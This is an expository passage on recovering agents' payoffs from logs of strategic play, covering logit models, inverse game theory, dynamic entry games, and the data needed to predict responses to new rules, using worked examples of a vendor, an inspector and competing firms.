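Analysts respond by reducing the number of unknowns. They may describe payoffs with a few parameters, for instance by letting a firm's profit depend only on a town's population and the number of competitors. They also commonly set the payoff of one action to zero whatever the rivals do, such as the payoff of staying out of a market. This is called a normalisation, which suggests a harmless choice of units, but it can change the prediction. Suppose the vendor earns 3 on a full day and 1 on a day when the inspector turns up and ends the selling early:

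| | Inspector at station | Inspector at market |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor at market | 3 | 1 |
| Vendor at station | 1 | 3 |

Here k is 2. An analyst who sets both station payoffs to zero gets a top row of 2 and −2, which has the same differences and fits the log just as well. The two tables give the same prediction for the fine. Suppose the city instead takes half of what the vendor earns at the station. The true station payoffs fall to 0.5 and 1.5, so the vendor is indifferent when 2.5q = 0.5(1 − q), and q drops to 1/6. In the normalised table, half of zero is still zero, so the analyst predicts no change.

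The normalisation is therefore safe if the new rules add a known amount to an action's payoff, but predictions based on it can be wrong if the rules' effect depends on the level the analyst set to zero. Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that payoffs known up to a constant are enough to work out an agent's best response to given behaviour by its rivals, but not its absolute welfare. The vendor in the example earns 2 a day on average, but the average in the normalised table is 0, so an analyst using the table would expect the vendor to quit for any job that paid more than 0.

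### What the logit model adds

Exact indifference is a strange thing to assume about a real vendor, who probably has reasons for going to one place or the other on a particular day. Economists usually represent these reasons as private shocks. Each action's payoff includes a random amount that the agent sees and nobody else does. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities have a simple form. Let p be the probability that the vendor goes to the market, and let τ be a number that measures how spread out the shocks are. Then

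ln(p/(1 − p)) = [qD₁ + (1 − q)D₂]/τ.

This is the logit model. If all agents choose this way, and each responds to the others' actual choice probabilities, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. We can compute the left side of the equation from the recorded actions. A vendor who goes to the market 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1, so the market must be better by about τ on average. Frequencies therefore measure how much better one action is than another, whereas under exact indifference all the actions an agent used had to be equally good.

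*Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2006; published in final form in 2010) developed this approach into a general method for games with private shocks. The analyst first estimates every agent's choice probabilities from the log, then treats them as known and converts them into payoff differences. As with the auction formula, the analyst never has to solve the game that produced the log, provided that all the logged play comes from the same equilibrium. Standard statistical software can usually handle the estimation. Bajari and colleagues applied the method to equity researchers' recommendations of high-technology stocks between 1998 and 2003, and found that strategic motives, which earlier empirical work had typically ignored, appeared to matter.

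In the vendor's case, the logit model adds nothing at first, because with p and q both at 1/2 the log-odds are zero and the equation is the same as before. The analyst sees only an average over the inspector's actions, and as Liu and Lin note, a payoff that depends strongly on a rival can have the same average as one that doesn't depend on the rival at all. The analyst can separate D₁ from D₂ only if the inspector's behaviour varies for some reason that doesn't affect the vendor's payoffs. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction.

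Suppose roadworks sometimes make the market hard for the inspector to reach. On those days the inspector is at the station 75% of the time, and the vendor goes to the market 73% of the time. The analyst now has a second equation, 0.75D₁ + 0.25D₂ = τ. Solving the two equations together gives D₁ = 2τ and D₂ = −2τ.

So k is twice τ, but the log doesn't contain τ either. If the shocks and the payoffs were all ten times as large, everyone would behave the same way. Analysts usually set τ to 1 or another fixed number and report payoffs in those units. This works for comparing payoffs, but a fine of 0.5 is in the city's currency, and converting it to the same units requires the true τ. In the city's currency, k is 1 if τ is 0.5 and 5 if τ is 2.5.

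Suppose the inspector also follows the logit model, and being in the right place is worth twice the τ of the inspector's own shocks. The model then reproduces every frequency in the log whether the vendor's τ is 0.5 or 2.5, but the two values lead to different predictions about the fine. If the vendor's τ is 0.5, the vendor goes to the market on about 38% of days in the new equilibrium, and the inspector goes to the station on about 62%. If it is 2.5, the figures are about 48% and 52%.

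The assumed shape of the shock distribution also strongly affects what an analyst infers about payoffs. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further restrictions on the shocks, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game with a finite table of payoffs. For example, suppose the vendor has no systematic preference between the two places, but the market's private appeal is +1 on 73% of days and −2.7 on the other 27%. These shocks average about zero, yet the vendor goes to the market 73% of the time. An analyst using the logit model would wrongly infer that the vendor systematically prefers the market.

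Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, agree that testable predictions need restrictions on the errors. They propose placing plausible conditions directly on how choice probabilities respond to payoffs, such as requiring that agents choose better actions more often. The theory can be tested in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) reports such a test on matching-pennies games, which have the same structure as the game between the vendor and the inspector. The pooled data were inconsistent with quantal response equilibrium, but the test could not reject quantal response behaviour for over half of the individual subjects. This result modestly supports the general idea, but not the logit form in particular. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can't run the same test. *Identification and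 Estimation of Games with Incomplete Information Using Excluded Regressors* gives conditions under which an analyst could estimate the shock distribution instead of assuming it, but they require variables that shift one agent's payoff over a wide range without affecting the others' payoffs.

### Inverse game theory

Computer scientists also study this problem, which they call inverse game theory. Their methods differ in what they assume and in whether they return one payoff table, a set of tables or a prediction of behaviour. These differences matter when predicting what happens under new rules.

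*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) showed that payoffs that fit an equilibrium can be computationally easy to find, even with many agents. It assumes that the analyst knows the equilibrium probabilities and the structure of the game, such as which roads make up each driver's route. It also assumes that each payoff is a sum of a few unknown parameters, such as the delay on each road. The equilibrium conditions are then linear inequalities, so a linear program can find parameters that satisfy them. If the analyst must also infer the structure, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

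Setting every parameter to zero always fits the log, and so does any rescaling of a solution, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to 1. This isn't enough to predict the effect of the fine. Suppose the two parameters are the value of a full day's selling and the value of a day cut short. The pairs (1, 0) and (3, −2) both sum to 1 and both fit the log, but k is 1 for the first and 5 for the second. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest picking one solution by a criterion such as sparsity, which favours solutions with many zeros, but meeting such a criterion doesn't make a solution more likely to be true. Their method is more promising if the log covers several versions of a game, such as a road network with different roads closed on different days, because each version adds inequalities on the same parameters and the new rules may be just another closure.

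*What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) uses the logit model to get a single answer in zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In these games the logit equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs, so a neural network can include the equilibrium calculation as one of its layers. Training starts from a guess at the payoffs, solves for the equilibrium, compares it with the logged actions and adjusts the guess. Ling and colleagues test this on a version of rock-paper-scissors, a one-card poker game and a security game. The payoffs can depend on outside conditions such as the weather, so the trained model can also forecast play under conditions absent from the training data. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that without a compact description of the payoffs, infinitely many payoff tables lead to the same play. They also fix the equivalent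 of τ at 1, so if the new rules involve money, the forecast is only as good as that number.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the answer to be unique in this setting. It assumes entropy regularisation, meaning that each agent maximises its expected payoff plus a bonus for randomising, which leads to the same logit formula. In a zero-sum game, both agents' choices depend on a single payoff table, so a game with m actions for one agent and n for the other gives m + n − 2 linear equations. A ten-by-ten game therefore has 100 unknown payoffs but only 18 equations. If the table is a weighted sum of d known features, the weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are independent, so a ten-by-ten game allows at most 18 features. Otherwise, the paper's method returns a set of possible weightings that fit the equations and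 fall within an assumed limit on size. This set is more useful for prediction than one weighting chosen arbitrarily from it, because the analyst can solve the new game for each weighting and see how far the answers differ.

Liao and colleagues assume that the size of the randomising bonus, which plays the role of τ, is known. This can be realistic when the agents are programs, since developers often train them with such a bonus and choose its size, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a vendor. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops the assumption, which brings back the scale problem, and resolves it by fixing the overall size of the weights. If that size is wrong by some factor, τ and all the payoffs are wrong by the same factor, but their proportions are still right. In simulations, the error in the proportions stayed low even when the assumed size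 was between a tenth and ten times the true size. An analyst could use these estimates to predict the effect of halving one payoff, but not the effect of a city fine of 0.5. The method also needs agents to favour some actions over others, which doesn't happen in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where players choose evenly whatever the stakes.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, assume no distribution of shocks and estimate every pair of payoff tables that could explain two agents' behaviour. They require only that the payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, or an approximate one in which neither could gain more than α by switching. Their results concern how many observations this takes. In an approximate equilibrium with n actions per agent, estimating the set to within ε, with a probability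 of error of at most δ, takes on the order of

(n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

observations when ε is small, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data.

The number grows without limit as α approaches zero because of rarely used actions. In an exact equilibrium, an action that an agent takes once in a million rounds must be exactly as good as its usual one, but an action it never takes could be far worse. No fixed log length is enough to distinguish these cases reliably. For exact equilibria, Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that each action an agent uses has at least some minimum probability.

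Even a perfectly estimated set can leave a wide range of predictions. If the vendor's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, k can be as large as 2. If the analyst also assumes that the vendor prefers to avoid the inspector, the predicted q after the fine still ranges from 0.625 to 1. The lower figure depends on the assumed limit on payoffs and would fall to about 0.56 if that limit were doubled. Barbara and colleagues mention counterfactual analysis as a use for their sets but do not carry one out. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, instead select one estimate from the many that fit. This gives a point prediction again, but the log supports that estimate no better than the rest of the set.

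*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011), the earliest of these works, comes closest to the question of new rules. It predicts behaviour without first choosing a single set of payoffs. It assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. For every set of weights, the predicted behaviour in the new game must leave agents with no more regret than the logged behaviour did in the old one, up to a constant factor. Many predictions may satisfy this condition, and the method picks the most random of them. In the original game, this choice also performs best in the worst case.

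Waugh and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated drivers with four routes each. They trained it on the original road network and then predicted behaviour after four changes. On their measure of error, a uniform guess scored about 6.8 and a perfect prediction 2.7. When the city added a highway, their method scored 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model that ignored strategic interaction. It also did better after an extra driver joined, after fuel became more important to the drivers, and after construction slowed the main road. The test favoured the method because the simulated drivers were in approximate equilibrium by design and the method used the same features that the drivers cared about. In a longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) added data on how hotel chains in Texas enter markets under different regulations.

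The method would have trouble predicting how the vendor responds to the fine. Nobody paid fines under the old rules, so a vendor who cares only about avoiding fines would have no regret in the log, and neither would one who cares only about paying them. Under the new rules, the first would never go to the market and the second always would. The prediction has to fit every possible set of weights, and no prediction fits both of these. In such cases the method allows violations at a penalty, so its answer depends partly on the penalty the analyst chose. The new highway caused less trouble because drivers on the old roads already faced different travel times and fuel costs. Nothing like the fine had varied before, so it fails Heckman's condition.

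## Why is the problem harder when today's actions shape tomorrow's game?

The vendor and the inspector start afresh each morning, so the vendor's choice reflects only that day's payoffs. Many decisions also affect later payoffs. A chain that builds a hotel this year will still own it next year, and other chains will take that into account before they build. An analyst who sees the hotel open can't tell whether the chain expects a good first year or is accepting a loss that year in return for later profits.

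Economists model these situations as dynamic games. Each period begins in a state x, which describes whatever carries over from the past, such as which firms are already in the market. The agents observe the state and choose actions. The state and actions determine current payoffs and the probabilities of each possible next state, called transitions. Agents value a payoff of 1 next period at β today, where the discount factor β is less than 1. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy depends only on the current state and the agent's own private shock, and the strategies form an equilibrium from every state onward.

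### Current payoff plus future value

Consider first a single firm with no rivals. Let u(x, a) be its payoff from action a in state x, and let V(x) be the total discounted payoff it expects from state x onward if it chooses well. Leaving aside the private shock, choosing a is worth

v(x, a) = u(x, a) + β E[V(x′) | x, a],

where x′ is next period's state. The last term is the continuation value. The logit formula still converts choice probabilities into differences between actions, but these are now differences in v. If a firm usually enters when it can, the analyst learns that entering is better on the whole, but not how much of the advantage comes in the first year.

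Some changes in payoffs therefore leave no trace in the log. Choose any number h(x) for each state, and add to the payoff of every action the amount

h(x) − β E[h(x′) | x, a].

Suppose this raises V by h(x) in every state. The continuation value of action a then rises by β E[h(x′) | x, a], which cancels the amount subtracted, so v(x, a) rises by h(x). The increase is the same for every action, so the firm's choices don't change, and the value of being in state x rises by h(x), as we supposed.

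For example, suppose β is 0.95 and a city charges firms a refundable deposit of 104.5 to enter a market, pays them 5.5 in each later year they stay, and gives them 110 when they leave. A firm in the market can leave and take 110 now, or it can stay, take 5.5 now and keep a claim to 110 next year, which is worth 104.5 today. Both options are worth 110, so the deposit doesn't affect when the firm leaves. It doesn't affect entry either, because the firm pays 104.5 for a claim worth 104.5. In the formula, h is 110 for a firm in the market and 0 for a firm outside it.

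In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) simulate a firm that pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost in each later period it stays, and recovers a scrap value when it leaves. They then estimate these amounts from the firm's choices under each of two common assumptions. The true amounts and the two sets of estimates, shown in the three columns below, all imply exactly the same choices.

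| | True values | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

The last column adds the city's deposit to the first column. The middle column instead uses h = −10, and an analyst who took that value literally would conclude that someone pays firms to enter.

*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that researchers cannot separate these three amounts using the usual records of entry and exit. Most of the applied studies it reviews set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero. For a hotel chain that owns its site, setting the scrap value to zero means assuming that the land and building are worth nothing when the hotel closes.

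With A actions and X states, the firm has A × X unknown payoffs, but the log provides only (A − 1) × X independent choice probabilities. The analyst is short one equation per state, which matches the one free number per state in h. So for a single agent, the h-shifts account for all of the ambiguity if the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks.

The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Programmers sometimes add bonuses for intermediate progress, but the program may then learn to collect bonuses instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it equals the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, where a potential is any number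 assigned to each state. Setting the potential to −h gives the expression above. They also showed that any other added reward can change the best behaviour unless the programmer assumes more about the environment. An analyst trying to infer payoffs therefore can't tell from the best behaviour alone whether they include a bonus of this form.

### What can still be predicted for a single agent

Heckman and Navarro (2007) concluded from this ambiguity that "the entire dynamic discrete choice project thus appears to be without empirical content". In *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017) quote this remark and reply that the response to a new rule can be identified even when the payoffs are not.

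When the new rules add the same known amounts to two payoff functions that differ by an h-shift, the functions still differ by that h-shift, so they still imply the same choices. In the simulation, a firm outside the market enters 73.0% of the time when demand is weak, and a subsidy of 0.9 raises this to 80.3% in all three columns. The firm also gains about 5.5 in all three.

If the true entry cost is 9, a subsidy of 10% of that cost is the same policy as a flat subsidy of 0.9. But an analyst who assumed a scrap value of zero would apply the 10% to a negative cost, making the subsidy a small tax, and would predict that entry falls to 72.5%. An analyst who assumed a fixed cost of zero would subtract 11.35 from the entry cost and predict that the firm enters 99.8% of the time and gains about 90. Halving the vendor's earnings at the station caused the same kind of problem.

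Kalouptsidi and colleagues show which payoff changes have identified effects on behaviour whatever the transitions are. Apart from adding known amounts to payoffs, the only such changes are multiplying all payoffs by a common factor and adding the same amount to every payoff, which does not affect behaviour. The effects of any other payoff change are identified only if the transitions meet certain conditions, which the analyst can check in the data but which rarely hold. The effect of removing an action is also identified if the transitions for the remaining actions do not change.

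Changes to the transitions themselves are generally not safe, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and, separately, Norets and Tang showed. An h-shift is invisible because the subtracted term exactly offsets the change in continuation value. That term was calculated with the old transitions, so under new ones the two no longer cancel. Suppose a new rule gives every active firm a 10% chance of losing its place in the market each period. In the column with a fixed cost of zero, a place is worth 110 more than with the true costs, so the risk of losing it costs the firm about 10 more per period. The two columns therefore predict different responses to the new rule, even though they imply the same behavior under the old ones.

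Some changes to transitions cause no problem for prediction because they affect only things the analyst already knows. In the simulation, demand moves between three levels, and the analyst knows the profit before fixed costs at each level. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues make the three levels equally likely in every period, the predicted entry rate is 87.0% in all three columns. The predictions agree because the costs in the model don't vary with demand, so h depends only on whether the firm is in the market, which the firm decides. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki consider land prices, which can affect the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value at once. In this case, the response to a change in how land prices evolve is not identified, and in their numerical example the usual assumptions can even give the response the wrong sign.

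The same thing can happen with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. They estimated one model with the conventional assumption that leaving land out of crops involves no switching cost, and another that used data on land resale prices instead. Both models gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But when replanting costs were changed to resemble a fertiliser tax, the conventional model predicted that cropland would expand, while the other predicted that it would shrink. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser. The conventional model could not capture this benefit, so the tax acted as a subsidy in that model. The researchers also rejected the conventional assumption based on the resale data, though using resale prices requires its own assumptions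 about the land market.

### Two firms, two payoff tables

With a rival in the market, even the effect of a known addition to payoffs may no longer be identified. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2017) show this with two identical firms that decide each period whether to be active. The state records which of them were active in the previous period. In the true model, an active firm earns 1.2 if it is alone and −1.2 if its rival is active too. Entering costs 0.2, and leaving brings in 0.1. In the alternative model, every payoff is zero unless both firms are active. The table shows what an active firm earns under each model.

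| Active last period | True model, rival out | True model, rival in | Alternative, rival out | Alternative, rival in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.506 |
| Only the rival | 1 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Only this firm | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Both firms | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.399 |

Both models have an equilibrium with the same choice probabilities, so we could not tell them apart even with an infinite log of actions from that equilibrium. Now suppose the cost of entry rises by 0.25. The next table gives the probability that a firm is active before and after the change.

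| Active last period | Before | After, rival's behaviour fixed (both models) | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Only the rival | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| Only this firm | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |
| Both firms | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.612 |

If the rival keeps to its old strategy, the firm faces a single-agent problem with a known addition to its payoffs, and both models predict that entry into an empty market falls from 0.576 to 0.527. In the new equilibrium, however, the true model predicts that entry rises to 0.634, while the alternative predicts that it falls to 0.516. An analyst who had estimated the alternative would get the direction of the effect wrong.

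Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the disagreement by treating the rival as part of the firm's environment. The rival's actions help determine the next state, so when its strategy changes, the transitions the firm faces change too. The firm's response to new transitions is generally not identified, even if the city, say, has only raised a fee.

A firm that was alone in the market last period shows how the disagreement develops. Before the entry fee rose, its rival entered with probability 0.305. If the firm stays, it expects to earn 1.2 × 0.695 − 1.2 × 0.305 = 0.468 this period in the true model and 1.51 × 0.305 = 0.461 in the alternative. The small gap makes up for the scrap value that the alternative leaves out. In both models, the rival first responds to the higher fee by entering less often, with probability 0.257. This reduced competition raises the firm's expected earnings to 0.583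 in the true model but lowers them to 0.388 in the alternative. In the true model, the higher fee therefore protects a firm already in the market, which makes an empty market more attractive to enter despite the fee.

The two models agreed about the old rules because, as in the vendor's case, the log gives information about payoffs only as averages over the rival's actions. A dynamic game has this ambiguity as well as the h-shifts. In the duopoly, each firm has 16 payoffs, and a symmetric equilibrium gives only four choice probabilities, which leaves 12 payoffs free. The h-shifts account for four of these, one for each state. The other eight come from averaging over the rival's two actions, one for each combination of state and the firm's own action.

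Only the averaging ambiguity spoils the prediction about the entry fee. Liu and Lin prove that an h-shift cannot be detected from players' actions, whatever strategy the rival plays, as long as the rules that turn actions into next states are fixed. So if the two models differed only by an h-shift, they would have had the same equilibria after the fee rose.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues always select a symmetric equilibrium, and they point out that the new equilibrium of one model is not an equilibrium of the other. This rules out the explanation that the models disagree because the new game has several equilibria and the calculation found a different one in each. Even an analyst who knew how firms choose among equilibria would not know which model to solve.

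In the alternative model, a firm earns the most when a newcomer joins it in the market, which few analysts would believe of two competing shops. Requiring that a rival's presence never raise profits would exclude these payoffs. Other alternatives would remain, because the true payoffs satisfy the requirement by a margin, and small changes to them along the free directions would satisfy it too. But the remaining disagreement could be much smaller than the one in the example. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that practically all relevant predictions in dynamic games are unidentified. They don't prove it, partly because checking their single-agent conditions in a game would require solving for the new equilibrium first. Their example shows that a prediction can fail badly, but not how badly predictions fail under assumptions that an economist would accept.

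### How wide the bounds are

An analyst who doubts the usual assumptions can drop them and report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do this for single agents. They keep every payoff function that fits the log and satisfies mild restrictions, such as that costs are not negative. They then search this set for the payoffs that give the lowest and highest values of the quantity the analyst wants to predict, solving the agent's problem under the new rules at the same time. If that quantity is a single number that varies continuously with payoffs and behaviour, its possible values fill the interval between the two extremes.

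The first test of the method uses a simulated firm that receives a subsidy of 20% of its entry cost. The subsidy makes the firm enter more often, but it also makes leaving less costly, since the firm can return cheaply later. The true effect is a fall of 6.4 percentage points in the share of time the firm spends in the market. If the analyst knows the firm's profit before fixed costs, sets the payoff of staying out to zero and assumes only that the other costs are not negative, the bounds run from no change to a fall of 12.4 points. Suppose the analyst also assumes that profits are higher when demand is stronger, and that entering costs more than one period's profit but less than the expected profit from staying forever. The smallest possible fall is then 3.4 points, so the analyst can conclude that the subsidy reduces the firm's time in the market. Under these assumptions, the data would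 also reject a scrap value of zero, which most applied studies assume.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues revisit a 2007 study of Colombian knitting mills by Das, Roberts and Tybout. The data cover 64 producers from 1981 to 1991, and the question is which export subsidy generates the most export revenue per peso. Das, Roberts and Tybout compared subsidies to export revenue, to the annual fixed cost of exporting and to the cost of starting to export, and ranked them in that order. They assumed that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting and that entry and fixed costs never vary. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced these assumptions with the mild restrictions from the simulation, adding them one group at a time.

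| Assumptions | Revenue subsidy | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are not negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| Also, limits on profits and entry costs | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| Also, scrap value does not vary with conditions | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because it adds a known percentage of an observed amount. With only the weakest assumptions, it could be better or worse than the fixed-cost subsidy. The limits on profits and entry costs are enough to rank it first. Ranking the other two requires the assumption that the scrap value is constant. Without that assumption, firms with low export revenues might recover the most by leaving. An entry subsidy would then encourage those firms to enter and leave while firms with high revenues stayed, and each peso of subsidy would generate more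 exports.

These intervals leave out sampling error, which is large with only 64 firms. Under the strongest assumptions, the interval for the entry-cost subsidy is only about 0.5 wide, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 13.6. The confidence interval for the fixed-cost subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7, overlaps with it, so the data don't firmly establish which subsidy is better.

The method does not yet cover games. The Colombian model assumes that each exporter is too small for the others to respond to it. With strategic rivals, the analyst would have to find the new equilibria for every set of payoffs that fits the log, and many more sets would fit. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) notes that when all firms move at once in each period, the number of extra restrictions needed to identify payoffs grows exponentially with the number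 of players. Each firm in the duopoly had 16 payoffs and four choice probabilities, but with five such firms, each would have 1,024 payoffs and 32 choice probabilities.

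## What extra data would pin the payoffs down?

Two payoff tables that fit one log equally well usually predict different behaviour in some other setting, so data from a setting where their predictions differ can tell them apart. A longer log of the vendor and the inspector choosing evenly would add nothing, but a few days of roadworks were enough to separate the vendor's gain when the inspector is at the station from the gain when the inspector is at the market.

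### Variables that move only the rival

The roadworks worked as an exclusion restriction because they changed where the inspector went without changing what the vendor could earn. In studies of firms, the usual candidate is something that directly affects one firm's profit but not its rivals'. For example, the distance from a chain's warehouse to a town affects the chain's costs, but it matters to a competing shop only because it changes how likely the chain is to open there. By comparing towns near the warehouse with towns far from it, an analyst can see how the shop responds to the likelihood of a rival. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) credits Tamer, and Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, with first showing in 2003 how much such restrictions reveal in games with a few actions.

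If the variable ranges widely enough, it can also replace assumptions about behaviour. A chain almost certainly opens a store next door to its warehouse and almost certainly doesn't open one a thousand miles away, so in these extreme cases the shop's decision barely depends on what it believes about the chain. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) uses such variation to identify payoffs without assuming that firms play a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Few real logs contain such extremes. The restriction can also be false. If the chain put its warehouse near towns where every shop does well, the analyst would see shops thriving next to rivals and underestimate how much a rival hurts a shop.

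In dynamic games, a rival's past can serve as the excluded variable. In the duopoly from the previous section, when a firm had been out of the market, its rival was active 57.6% of the time if the rival had also been out and 84.2% if it had been in. The assumption is that the rival's past matters to the firm only because it predicts what the rival does now. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) lists this as one of two restrictions common in applied work. The other is that the analyst knows the payoff of one action, typically staying out. Together they cut each firm's unknown payoffs from 16 to four, the same as the number of choice probabilities. They also rule out the misleading alternative model, in which the payoff from entering alongside an active rival depended on whether the rival was new to the market.

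To know the payoff of staying out, an analyst needs to know what a firm recovers when it leaves (its scrap value), which records of actions rarely include. Even a good excluded variable doesn't remove this requirement. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) simulates an entry game in which each firm has a characteristic that affects only its own profit, and the analyst still has to take the scrap value as given.

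### Payments of a known size

We know from the roadworks that the vendor's k is twice τ, but not what either is worth in the city's currency. We could work out both values from a fine the vendor has actually faced. Suppose the city tried a fine of 0.5 at the market, and during the trial the vendor went there on 37.5% of days, a log-odds of −0.51, while the inspector went to the station on 62.2%. Without the fine, the same inspector behaviour would have given the vendor a log-odds of 2 × 0.622 − 2 × 0.378 = 0.49. The fine therefore lowered the log-odds by 1, so 0.5/τ = 1, which makes τ 0.5 and k 1.

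The inspector's movements could vary during the trial because the log records them. If the logit model is right, the analyst can now predict the response to a fine of a different size.

### How many settings are enough

Liu and Lin calculate how much variation an analyst needs if payoffs can depend in any way on the state, the agent's action and the rivals' actions. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, and that the agent's payoffs are the same in every setting. Settings can then differ only in the transition law, which turns actions into next period's state, and in the rivals' policy, which is how often they take each action in each state.

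Removing the h-shifts requires data from a second transition law, such as one that makes licences expire sooner. Under a single law, the agent's choices don't reveal these shifts, whatever the rivals do. With two suitably different laws, the only shift that stays hidden is adding the same constant to every payoff.

New transition laws, in turn, can't undo the averaging over rivals' actions. Consider a shop that decides each year whether to open, and whose rival responds to whether the shop was open the year before. Add the following amounts to the shop's payoff, whether or not it opens this year:

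| Shop last year | Rival out this year | Rival active this year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| Open | −1 | 4 |

If the rival is active 50% of the time after the shop was closed and 20% after it was open, the added amounts average zero in both rows. If those figures are 90% and 40%, the amounts average 1 in both rows. Under either policy, the shop gets the same extra amount on average whether it opens or closes, so its choices don't change, and you couldn't tell from a log covering both policies whether these amounts were part of its payoff. But if the rival is active 50% of the time after a closed year and 30% after an open one, the averages are 0 and 0.5. Opening now would then bring an average of 0.5 extra next year, so the shop would open more often.

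The general count follows from the same reasoning. With M states and B combinations of rivals' actions, a table like this one has MB entries. To stay hidden under a given rival policy, its average must be the same in all M states, which is M − 1 conditions. With E policies there are (M − 1)E conditions, so at least MB − (M − 1)E entries remain free. One free entry is unavoidable, because it is the constant. Removing the others requires

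E ≥ (MB − 1)/(M − 1),

rounded up to a whole number. When M and B are both 2, this is three.

Liu and Lin check a case with two states, two rival actions and two actions for the agent, which has eight unknown payoffs. Three rival policies under one transition law give six independent equations. Observing the same policies under a second law raises the number to seven, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

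The number of rival policies the analyst must observe grows quickly with the number of rivals. In the five-firm market from the previous section, each firm has four rivals, so there are 32 states and 16 combinations of rivals' actions, and the analyst needs 17 rival policies. Restricting the payoffs reduces this number. If each rival's effect on profit doesn't depend on which other rivals are present, six policies are enough. If profit also changes by the same amount for each additional rival, three are enough. Under either restriction, one transition law can also suffice, but if each rival has a separate effect, the analyst then needs at least ten policies. All these counts are minimums that well-chosen settings can reach. If the state records last period's actions, as it does in most entry games, unrestricted payoffs remain partly ambiguous however many rival policies the analyst observes.

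### Identified but barely measured

The three rival policies could be as close as 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% and still satisfy the count. The analyst could then solve for the payoffs exactly with unlimited data, but payoff estimates from any real log would be mostly noise.

In the vendor's case, the difference between D₁ and D₂ is τ times the change in the vendor's log-odds, divided by the change in q. When the roadworks raised q from 0.50 to 0.75, the log-odds rose by 1, so the difference was 4τ. A sampling error of 0.05 in the change in log-odds would produce an error of 0.2τ in this estimate. If the roadworks had raised q only to 0.51, the same sampling error would have produced an error of 5τ, which is larger than the difference being estimated. Recovering the original precision would take 625 times as much data.

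Liu and Lin prove that this problem affects every design. If the spread of rival policies is a tenth as large, measuring how a rival affects payoffs takes about 100 times as much data. Effects that depend on two rivals jointly are even harder to measure. Suppose two rivals are each active half the time, independently of each other, and both then become active 60% of the time. The chance that both are active rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Of that rise, 0.10 is proportional to the changes in the rivals' individual frequencies, so only 0.01 helps separate the pair's joint effect from their individual effects. Measuring a joint effect with a tenth of the spread therefore takes about 10,000 times as much data. Adding transition laws doesn't help, because they change the agent's future but not the mix of rivals it faces.

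Ordinary standard errors may not reflect this, since they typically treat the estimated rival policies as exact. In one of Liu and Lin's simulations, with two rivals and 500 markets, a conventional 95% interval for one rival's effect contained the true value only 78% of the time.

### American and Southwest

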